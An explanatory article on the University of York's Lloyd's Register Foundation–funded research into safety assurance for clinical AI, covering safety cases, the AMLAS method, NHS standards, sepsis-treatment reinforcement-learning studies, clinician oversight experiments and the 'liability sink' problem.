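# The University of York's research on the safety assurance of clinical AI, funded by Lloyd's Register Foundation

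## The York programme and the idea of a safety case

Since the late 2010s a group at the University of York, led largely by the computer scientist Ibrahim Habli, has applied the methods of safety engineering to artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care. These methods developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a company must show, before a system enters service, that it has found the ways the system could hurt people and has brought them under control. The group's central idea is that an AI tool should likewise enter clinical use only with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the tool is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Much of the funding comes from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering research and owns Lloyd's Register Group, a business that provides independent assurance for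 ships, energy plants and other industrial assets.

### People and funding

Lloyd's Register Foundation came to the subject through robotics. In March 2016 it gathered a panel of experts in London, and its *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) set out their findings that October, with assurance and certification among four priority areas for further work. Engineers normally certify a machine by testing it against a specification, but a machine that keeps learning in service may learn something that invalidates the test result. The panel noted that engineers could switch the learning off before the test and leave it off, but the technology would then lose some of its potential. A year later, the University of York (2017) announced a partnership with the Foundation and cited the review as finding that assurance and regulation were one of the biggest obstacles to gaining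 the benefits of such systems.

That partnership was the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), to which the Foundation pledged £10 million and the university £2 million. It began in January 2018 under John McDermid, a York professor of software safety, with funding for five years, and covered cars and ships as well as hospitals. The university launched its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), in May 2024. The Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page describes a £10 million partnership and lists a grant of £13.9 million for the whole period from 2017 to 2028. If that grant includes the original £10 million pledge, the Foundation is contributing only about £4 million to the new partnership.

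Habli was one of the AAIP's academic leads and is now the CfAA's research director. He had worked with the NHS since 2015, through a Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship, on ways to show that digital health systems are safe. Yan Jia, a York lecturer, builds and analyses machine-learning models for problems such as sepsis treatment. Mark Sujan works on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another. Zoe Porter, a philosopher by training, works on moral responsibility. Most of the clinical perspective comes from Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant who heads clinical AI at Bradford Teaching Hospitals. In the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, Lawton describes an experiment he repeats every few weeks, in which he switches on an automated system for weaning a patient off a ventilator and watches it. He has never let it run for more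 than four hours, because it eventually does something that makes no sense to him and cannot explain why. He also complains that developers bring hospitals a finished product and write a safety case only when someone asks for one.

The Foundation paid for only part of York's clinical research. The University of York's *Health and social care* page lists AAIP-funded work on ambulance response, medication management, human factors, and the safety of the AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London that recommends treatment for sepsis. UK Research and Innovation, the public funding agency, paid for DAISY, a proof-of-concept triage system for emergency departments. The MPS Foundation, a research funder set up by the Medical Protection Society, paid for Shared CAIRE, a York and Bradford project on how clinicians and AI might share decisions.

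### From hazard to argument

Suppose an eye clinic wants software that sorts retinal scans by urgency. The harm to avoid is loss of sight. A hazard is a situation that could lead to that harm if nobody controls it, such as a patient with urgent disease waiting in the routine queue. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, warns against treating the result as an objective fact, since nobody can put firm numbers on factors such as the quality of the training data or how staff will use the tool in practice. A safety requirement is a condition that the system, or part of it, must meet to keep the hazard under control. Safety assurance is all the work of giving justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe, and the safety case sets out the reasons for that confidence.

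Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses a different shape for each kind of statement. A very small diagram for the imaginary eye clinic might contain the following.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (the top claim) | Rectangle | The sorting software is acceptably safe in this clinic's referral pathway |
| Context | Rounded box | Adult patients; two named scanner models; a specialist looks at every "routine" scan within a week |
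| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over the ways an urgent patient could end up waiting too long |
| Sub-goal 1 | Rectangle | The software rarely sorts an urgent scan as routine |
| Sub-goal 2 | Rectangle | When it does, the specialist finds the mistake in time |
| Evidence for sub-goal 1 | Circle | Test results on local scans, broken down by type of error, scanner and patient group |
| Evidence for sub-goal 2 | Circle | Results of a supervised trial with the clinic's own staff |

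Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. If the clinic buys a third model of scanner, it is operating outside the stated context, and its argument no longer holds even though the software is unchanged. If the specialist's weekly review becomes monthly, sub-goal 2 fails even though the test results are unchanged. A developer can still draw a tidy diagram when the evidence is weak, but the notation lets a critical reader quickly find where the evidence is weak.

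Developers of clinical AI more often offer an accuracy score, which fills only one of those circles, usually badly. If 50 of 1,000 scans are urgent, software that never calls anything urgent is 95% accurate but misses every patient who could go blind. Software that catches 48 of the 50 and raises 80 false alarms is only 91.8% accurate. Most eye doctors would prefer the second, provided the clinic can handle the false alarms.

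York's own manual, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, including Habli and Jia, 2021), illustrates this with real systems. It uses published results for a retinal referral model that classed urgent cases as routine 13 times on the test set, compared with 20 times for one human specialist. An overall score would hide this comparison. A score can also hide which patients the errors affect. The data behind a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure came mostly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for women too. Some of the risk also lies outside the model. Predictions of death among intensive care patients with COVID-19 depend heavily on whom a hospital admits to intensive care, which changes with the number of free beds.

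At least some manufacturers judge the safety of their models mostly by performance metrics. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, questioned two manufacturers, one with a breast-screening tool and one with a model that predicts who will need unplanned care, and both did this. The breast-screening company found it hard to separate better performance from better safety, though it granted that safety in the wider system required more than metrics. Two companies are too few to show how common the practice is.

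### What Habli means by "AI safety"

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because the definition refers to use, it treats safety as a property of a tool in its setting, with its scanners, staff and patients, and a model cannot be judged safe in itself. "Caused" includes indirect causes, which matters for clinical decision support, where software informs or recommends a decision that a clinician then makes. "Harm" primarily means physical and psychological damage. Habli considers discrimination and loss of privacy serious whether or not they count as safety matters, and thinks safety engineers should include them where they causally affect the outcome. He finds surgery an awkward case because a surgeon deliberately harms the patient with every incision, and the expected benefit justifies it.

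"Unacceptable" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. Habli treats acceptability as a social question that depends on who is asked and what else is at stake, and wants patients and other affected people, or representatives they trust, to help answer it. This identifies whom a hospital should involve but sets no threshold. Hawkins and colleagues are a little more concrete, saying that developers can base their criteria on the performance of the existing service, established standards, or the views of experts and users.

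Habli says two features of modern AI make all this harder. The first is opacity, the difficulty of explaining how a model reached its output. The second is what he calls under-specificity, the gap between what people want from a tool and the concrete specification its developers work from. For example, a doctor who wants "urgent cases seen first" has not yet given an engineer a requirement that can be tested. General-purpose language models widen the gap because their makers often avoid naming a purpose, and a hospital cannot easily list the hazards of a tool with no stated purpose. In the public debate about AI, Habli objects both to the playing down of present dangers and to what he calls "an unhealthy fixation on existential threats".

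### The English standards

England already has two mandatory standards for health software, and both require a clinical safety case, as Laher and colleagues note. The manufacturer and the organisation deploying the product each do their own risk assessment. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, they must run a proportionate process for managing clinical risk, keep clinical safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other body that deploys the product. Under the NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements*, it must set up a framework for managing the clinical risks of introducing a new or modified system. The current DCB0129 took effect on 1 July 2018, when its scope grew to include medical devices, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk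 Management* (2018).

The framework behind these standards dates from 2013, before hospitals used much machine-learning software. In a conventional program, a person writes the rules, so a reviewer can read the rule that triggers a dosing alert and correct the faulty line if the alert is wrong. A machine-learning model has no such line because its behaviour comes from training data. It can fail on patients unlike those in the data, and a tester who finds a fault may not know how to change the model to remove it.

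In the opinion piece *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025), an NHS pharmacist, argues that AI breaks three assumptions in the standards: that a system behaves consistently, that testing reveals all its risks, and that conditions in use match those in testing. The first criticism applies more to chatbots and systems that keep adapting than to a fixed image classifier, which will normally give the same answer each time for the same scan. The other two apply to nearly any learned model. The requirement for a safety case still suits learned software as well as any other, but developers lack a method for producing the evidence. NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly to take account of AI, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

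### AMLAS, stage by stage

York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to address that lack. It sets out six stages that run alongside the development of a model. Each stage ends with part of a safety argument, based on a GSN template from the guidance, and together these parts form the safety case for the machine-learning component. The work starts from a hazard analysis of the whole service. In the eye clinic, that analysis found that an urgent patient may wait too long and produced a safety requirement for the referral system: patients with urgent disease must see a specialist in time.

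Stage 1, scoping, determines which part of that requirement the machine-learning component must meet. Developers describe the clinical pathway, the equipment and the people, and ask how the component could contribute to the hazard. If a specialist checks every scan, the component's requirement may be less strict, but the team must also allow for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. At this stage, the requirement does not mention any technology and might read, "the sorting step shall identify patients who need urgent care."

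In stage 2 the team turns this into testable requirements for the model. These always include performance, such as a maximum rate of urgent scans classed as routine, and robustness, such as keeping to that rate on both scanners and across ethnic groups. Clinicians and other experts then review the requirements, or the team simulates a system that meets them, to check that meeting them would control the hazard. Later testing will not catch a mistake made at this stage, because it checks only whether the model meets the requirements.

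Stage 3 produces data requirements and three datasets. The data must be relevant to the clinic, complete across the expected variation, accurate and suitably balanced. The labels that doctors attach to the scans must be accurate too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Developers build the model with the first dataset and check it with the second. A separate team collects the third, which the developers never see, to find ways to make the model fail.

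Stage 4 produces the model, a log of the choices behind it and the results of internal tests. Several candidate models may meet the minimum requirements, each better at a different kind of case, and the team has to choose between them. In the eye clinic, a lower threshold for "urgent" catches more disease but also puts more healthy people on the urgent list.

Stage 5, verification, uses the hidden data and checks each requirement at least once, producing a set of results. Some checks may be mathematical proofs, which can be exact but of little practical use. For example, a proof that a network's answer stays the same when pixel values shift by less than 0.06 is little help in predicting how well the network will work on an image taken in rain.

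In Stage 6, the team puts the model into the working system. They log the errors they expect, with planned responses, and record the results of tests on realistic scenarios. The model may first run in the background while the old system stays in control, or advise clinicians, who can overrule it, in a six-month hospital trial. Monitoring continues afterwards because the safety argument rests on assumptions about patients and equipment that may stop being true.

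The team can also follow the chain backwards. If the model fails on scans from one machine in stage 5, they can trace the failed requirement to the hazard that is no longer controlled, in this case delayed care for a patient, and then return to the data or the requirement.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, on the assumption that the hazard analysis of the wider system was sound. It mainly addresses offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before use. The AI Clinician instead used reinforcement learning on records of treatments and patient outcomes. Hawkins and colleagues offered less guidance for such systems, suggesting that the parts of AMLAS on safety requirements and data would carry over best.

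## From hazard analysis to model design: two studies of sepsis treatment

The York group used sepsis treatment to try its methods on reinforcement learning, for which AMLAS offered less guidance. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, sepsis affected about 250,000 people a year in the UK and killed 48,000 of them, according to *AI Clinician XP2*, a ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry for an Imperial College London study. A patient's blood pressure may fall so low that the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and harms the organs, while too much vasopressor can push blood pressure dangerously high. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, and practice varies widely.

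### The AI Clinician

In reinforcement learning, a program observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. It searches for the policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, that will collect the most reward over time. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, which would be unethical with critically ill patients. Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and their colleagues at Imperial therefore trained the AI Clinician, published in 2018, on the records of patients whom doctors had already treated. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive care.

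*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes the AI Clinician's design. The system sorts each four-hour block of a patient's record into one of 750 states. It has 25 possible actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The Imperial team used the records to estimate how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each action, and then computed the policy with the highest expected reward. On average, this policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had.

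### Judging a policy from old records

The value of a policy is the average reward that patients would collect if doctors followed it. No patient in MIMIC-III had received the AI Clinician's treatment, so the team had to estimate its value from patients treated by doctors. It used a form of importance sampling, which gives each patient's history a weight:

w = ∏ₜ π_AI(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctor(aₜ | sₜ)

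Here sₜ is the patient's state at step t and aₜ is the action the doctor took. The top of the fraction is the probability that the AI policy would take that action, the bottom is the probability that doctors would take it, and ∏ multiplies the fractions for all the steps. If the AI policy picks a single action in each state, one disagreement makes the top of a fraction zero and removes the whole history from the estimate. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one in 1,000 ten-step histories will match throughout. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, found that a sepsis cohort of 3,855 patients shrank to an effective sample of a few dozen.

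Komorowski, Faisal and Leo Celi, three of the AI Clinician's makers, co-wrote that paper and a longer, earlier one. The earlier paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), describes policies trained on sepsis records that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm rated an option doctors had rarely tried as potentially better. The group also estimated the values of a learned policy, the doctors' policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating anyone. The estimates were too close and too variable to support firm conclusions about which was best.

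Jeter and colleagues raised this kind of objection to the AI Clinician itself. They noted that in most of the Imperial team's 500 model runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling counts the deaths of very sick patients against the doctors but ignores them when scoring an AI policy that would have acted differently. They also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Their model recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for much of a 15-hour period.

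Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that neither a different model trained on different patients nor a single hand-picked case could show how their model behaved. They attributed the no-drug result to the method, which scores that policy only on patients who never needed drugs and so were healthier. Their own policy gave more vasopressor than doctors did, so it could not have benefited in the same way. In 513 of the 750 states, it chose an action that doctors had taken more than 5% of the time. They also stressed that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients.

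They were right about the rebuilt model. But their explanation of the no-drug result supports the broader complaint, because they concede that the method can rank a plainly bad policy above real doctors, depending on which patients remain in the sample. The AI policy is much more sensible than giving no drugs, but its score also depends on which patients' doctors happened to agree with it. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still recommends treating most outputs of such algorithms as hypotheses to test.

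The York studies used the same database to measure how often a model would recommend something that clinicians consider dangerous. This narrower question is easier to answer because it requires only the patient's recorded state and the model's recommendation, without guessing who would have survived.

### Sudden changes of dose

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) considered how sepsis is treated on the ward before designing the model. They adapted a 2017 system that used a neural network to choose doses and was related to the AI Clinician; Komorowski had worked on both. In their proposed workflow, staff screen a patient for sepsis and a doctor proposes doses. The doctor then sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory software shows its recommendation first. Asking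 for the doctor's view beforehand would let researchers measure how much the model changes it, and a hospital could drop this step once it had good reason to trust the model.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then looked for hazards in the delivery of vasopressors. They used SHARD, a method from a 1999 York doctoral thesis that adapts a technique for studying chemical plants. For each flow of information in a system, the analyst asks what would happen under five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. Under "omission", the hazard was giving no vasopressor; under "commission", giving an unnecessary one; and under "late", giving one after a delay. The team left out "early" because clinicians were still studying whether earlier treatment helps. "Incorrect" covered three hazards: the wrong drug, a wrong individual dose,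 and a sudden change between two consecutive doses.

Jia and colleagues concentrated on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes. A sharp cut in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause very high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. The team worked backwards through the workflow and listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Six arise when staff give the drug, such as a kinked line, a failed pump or a nurse's arithmetic error. Three concern the doctor's decision, such as accepting a sharp change from the model because of automation bias. Five lie in the model's design and training, and five in its input data, such as test results from the wrong patient.

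The requirements for the model address the five design and training causes.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in recommended dose "close to clinician practice" | The model recommends a sharp change (the combined result of the causes below) |
| R1 | Inputs that describe the patient well enough to control sudden changes | Missing inputs |
| R2 | A reward that recognises the desired clinical outcome | A coarse reward |
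| R3 | A cost function, the quantity that training minimises, that penalises hazardous behaviour | An unsuitable cost function |
| R4 | Training settings tuned on separate validation data | Poorly tuned settings |
| R5 | Patients selected by the recognised definition of sepsis | Unsuitable training data |

The team first retrained the 2017 design with only small changes and called the result the original policy. For each of 2,160 test patients, they found the largest change in vasopressor dose from one step to the next, and counted it as dangerous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). Under the doctors' recorded treatment, 60 patients (3%) had a dangerous change, compared with 756 (35%) under the original policy.

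Jia and colleagues then made two changes. They gave the model a new input, the relative change from the patient's previous vasopressor dose, and they added a penalty to the cost function, which became:

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁·max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − Q_thresh, 0) + λ₂·max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

L is the loss and θ is the network's adjustable weights. Q(s, a; θ) is the network's estimate of the total future reward if a patient in state s receives action a. Q_target is a reference value, equal to the reward recorded at that step plus the discounted value of the best next action, and E is the average over the training examples. The squared term therefore pulls the network's estimates towards the reference values. The λ₁ term, which was already in the 2017 design, discourages estimates larger than a threshold, Q_thresh.

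The λ₂ term is new. V_change is the dose the model recommends minus the dose at the previous step. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a fall counts as much as a rise. The "max" makes the penalty zero for changes up to 0.75 mcg/kg/min, and beyond that the penalty grows with the excess. λ₂ sets the penalty's weight relative to everything else the model is learning.

After retraining, 170 patients (8%) had a jump above the limit, 77.5% fewer than under the original policy. Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified policy met R0. The improvement is large, but R0 doesn't specify an acceptable percentage, and 8% is nearly three times the doctors' 3%. A stricter reader could conclude from the same result that the model had failed. R0 also uses current practice as its standard, although the reason for building such a model was evidence that current practice is not the best available.

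The measure has a further weakness, because the team penalised jumps above 0.75 in training and then counted jumps above 0.75 in testing. The test used new patients, so it does show that the effect of the training carried over to people outside the training data. But the model chooses among five dose bands, with medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 mcg/kg/min. A jump from zero to the top band is a change of 0.786 and is penalised, but a jump to the top from the lowest active band is a change of 0.746, so it escapes the penalty and counts as safe. A model could avoid the penalty by making more of these slightly smaller jumps, and the published results would not show this because they divide patients only at 0.75. The 2017 design also worked in four-hour blocks. If the York version kept them, a jump between blocks is only a rough guide to how the dose changes at the pump, where a nurse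 may adjust it in small steps.

The team brought the analysis together in bow-tie diagrams. Each has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers that should stop one leading to another drawn between them. In one diagram, the unwanted event is the model recommending a sharp change, and the new penalty is a barrier. In a second, the event is a patient receiving a sharp change, and its causes include the model's recommendation and the kinked line. The barriers in this diagram include the pump's alarm and nurses raising concerns with the doctor.

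The top claim of the safety case, written in Goal Structuring Notation, is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is controlled. The arguments about fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards are left undeveloped. The argument about the sudden change relies on six barriers. One is the evaluation of the model, and the evidence for it is the comparison of 3%, 35% and 8%. Another is interpretability, which should help the doctor make an informed final decision. The evidence for that is a ranking of which inputs best predict whether the modified policy recommends any vasopressor at all. Jeter and colleagues had criticised a similar ranking for the AI Clinician because it did not explain individual recommendations, and Komorowski and colleagues agreed that it could not. The ranking is therefore weak evidence for a barrier that has to help one doctor treat one patient,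 particularly when the hazard concerns the size of a dose. Jia and colleagues present this work as a way to reduce risk before a pilot study and a randomised trial, neither of which they ran.

### Four dangerous scenarios

A year later, York and Imperial applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician itself in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The team evaluating the system included its makers Komorowski, Faisal and Anthony Gordon. They had no agreed standard of good sepsis treatment to test against, so they used expert opinion and the literature to define four decisions they considered obviously dangerous, covering too little and too much of each drug.

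The definitions use two blood pressure measurements, both in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure (CVP) is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and it roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
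| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 mcg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15 and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Festor and colleagues first compared the existing AI Clinician with the doctors, varying the blood pressure thresholds because medicine has no clear cut-off for "low" or "high". The AI made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which had by far the fewest cases, the difference was not statistically significant. The test treated every data point as independent even though many came from the same patient, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are.

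The group then changed the reward. The original AI Clinician received its reward only at the end, according to whether the patient survived. The new version also lost 30 points whenever a decision in the training data matched one of the four scenarios. Festor and colleagues found the figure of 30 by trial and error, as enough to change the policy. They then counted unsafe decisions across 984,269 data points:

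| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions | Share of data points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Modified AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The modified version made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician. The reduction is modest given that the group regarded these decisions as obviously dangerous, and nearly 19,000 remained. A penalty only makes the model less likely to choose an unsafe action, whereas a simple rule outside the model could block it. The counts also come from the training dataset, although under AMLAS, models should be verified on data that the developers have never seen. Jia and colleagues had at least tested their model on separate patients.

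The comparison with clinicians depends heavily on scenario A, which accounts for most of their unsafe decisions but where the label "unsafe" is open to doubt. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and low lactate, a sign that the tissues were getting enough oxygen. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They also acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Leaving their blood pressure untreated would count as a human error and would also distort what the model learned. The label is also open to doubt in scenario B, because a doctor may deliberately raise the blood pressure of a patient with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage. A later simulation study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative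 decision-making within intensive care*, objects more generally that sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth, so any such labels are partly subjective.

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy. The median was 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the modified one and 0 for the clinicians. They took this as a sign that the added safety reduced performance only slightly. But the two AI policies were scored with different reward functions, and the modified one was bound to score lower because its function included extra penalties. The 9.5-point drop could reflect worse treatment, the extra penalties or both.

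The gap between the AI and the clinicians is even harder to believe. On the AI Clinician's original scale, where survival scores +100 and death −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient lived, and a value of 0 would mean that about half died. Komorowski and colleagues reported actual mortality of 22.5% in their data. The values may still be useful for comparing versions of a model during development, but they are not evidence of lives saved. Festor and colleagues did not assess patient outcomes after safe or unsafe decisions, because they faced the same problem of judging one treatment policy from records of another.

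The researchers call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". The study covers only four scenarios and leaves out many other hazards, such as giving a large dose of fluid to someone with heart failure. It also does not address the parts of AMLAS on data management and field testing.

### Towards the bedside

Imperial has since taken the AI Clinician into NHS hospitals, but so far only for research. In January 2022 an ethics committee gave a favourable opinion for a study in two NHS trusts, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The plan was to run the system in "shadow mode", in which it processes patients' data but the doctors on duty do not see its recommendations. A later stage would show clinicians the recommendations to find out whether they considered the tool acceptable. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry describes the shadow study as done, with off-duty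 intensive care clinicians reviewing batches of patient data, but gives no results.

Researchers outside Imperial have also used the model. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) based a tool for intensive care clinicians on the model, and treated it as an open question whether clinicians would do better with such a tool than without one.

Imperial's next study, XP2, was to test whether the AI Clinician could feasibly run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. It was to include 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, and finish in June 2023. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry record, shows no update since 28 February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown.

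## The clinician's part: oversight, responsibility and liability

Like most clinical decision support, the AI Clinician leaves the final decision to a doctor, so its safety depends partly on whether that doctor notices a bad recommendation. Since 2020 the York group has questioned how much this arrangement protects patients and whether it is fair to the doctor.

### Control and understanding

*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) starts with moral responsibility and leaves the law aside. Many philosophers, following Aristotle, hold people responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood what they were doing and the likely consequences. A person who lacked control or understanding has an excuse, unless they lacked it through recklessness or negligence.

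They argue that AI advice weakens both conditions, using the AI Clinician as their example. A doctor can decide whether to follow its recommendation but does not control how the system reaches it. The system uses only electronic data, so it may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. A doctor might dismiss a bizarre blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the system may treat it as accurate. The doctor's understanding is also weaker because many of the system's recommendations are opaque even to its designers, and because sepsis has no agreed best treatment to judge the advice against.

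This leaves the doctor with two poor options. They can work out the treatment independently, in which case the tool adds little, or accept the advice blindly and give up still more control and understanding.

Habli and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot assure such a tool in isolation. The same bad recommendation may do no harm on a quiet ward, where a consultant rejects it, but serious harm on a busy one, where a tired trainee accepts it. The system that needs assurance therefore includes the doctor, and it changes after launch because staff who come to rely on a tool may check it less. The group wants "dynamic" assurance, in which hospitals collect data on how clinicians use the tool and engineers revise their risk estimates. It also wants developers and safety engineers to share moral accountability for harm, but concedes that they do not fully meet the two conditions either.

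Doctors have more options between repeating the work and accepting advice blindly than the paper suggests. A doctor can responsibly rely on a blood analyser without knowing how it works, because laboratories have measured how often and when it is wrong. With similar evidence about an AI tool, a doctor could accept its advice where it has proved reliable and think hard about the rest. A doctor can also reject a plainly dangerous dose without working out the ideal one.

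Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, consider a doctor who decides first and then compares the decision with the AI's. They object that this helps only when the doctor and the AI agree. If the two disagree, the doctor must again choose between personal judgement and advice that nobody can examine. But a disagreement could prompt the doctor to ask a colleague, which might be worthwhile even if it saves no time. All of this depends on doctors being able to recognise bad advice.

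### Doctors faced with unsafe advice

Researchers at Imperial, including makers of the AI Clinician, tested that ability in a simulated ward. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six mannequins with simulated sepsis, using a bedside monitor, a paper chart and the help of a researcher playing a nurse. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen and could then change the doses. The researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. They had invented all the recommendations, and two of the six that each doctor saw were deliberately unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing.

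The doctors would have stopped unsafe advice in 83% of the 76 trials that included it, and let it through in about 13. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, because it also counts cases where doctors asked for a second opinion, on the assumption that a senior colleague would have rejected the advice. Some of these doctors might have asked anyway, since doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then followed a script to try to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

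A doctor can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The researchers measured influence as:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. Safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly on this measure.

The screen also showed four explanations: how far the recommended dose outscored the alternatives, its predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the gaze of 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, compared with 704), but almost all of the extra fixations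 were on the recommendation itself. Attention to the explanations did not rise significantly, though the sample was too small to rule out a real increase. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at each one. Every doctor saw all four explanations each time, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations changed any decision. Still, the results give little support for counting interpretability as a barrier against harm, as York's 2021 sepsis safety case did.

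The study's conditions made the doctors' task easier. They were under no time pressure, they knew that nobody had tested the AI on live patients, and a third of the advice they saw was dangerous. A tool that is wrong once in 200 cases would give them far less reason to stay alert, and automation bias would be more likely. The doctors had also just worked out their own doses, so the study cannot show that a quick check of the advice without that step would be enough. Time pressure may make mistakes worse as well as more likely. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, describes an experiment in which pathologists who followed wrong advice under time pressure strayed further from the correct answer.

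### The liability sink

If a doctor follows a bad AI recommendation and the patient is injured, a court's decision about who owes compensation may not match the moral judgement of whether the doctor is to blame. Lawton and colleagues argue that legal liability will tend to fall on the doctor even when the AI was a major cause. They call such a doctor a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip.

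Their argument depends on whom the patient can sue. The patient could sue the developer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. But the patient would have to prove a defect in opaque software, which is slow and expensive. The Act also appears not to cover software supplied without hardware, and whether a product is defective depends on its state when supplied, so later updates do not count. Claiming that the doctor was negligent is easier. The hospital then pays, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence (vicarious liability), but only once the court has found the doctor at fault. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute, but would face the same problems of proof, and the developer's contract might rule it out.

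Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* that a lawsuit harms a doctor professionally and personally even if the hospital pays. They add that developers who escape liability have little reason to make a tool safer than its sales require. In their view, a developer shares moral responsibility if it acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Their point about incentives is stronger than their point about lawsuits, because it holds even if every doctor is fully insured.

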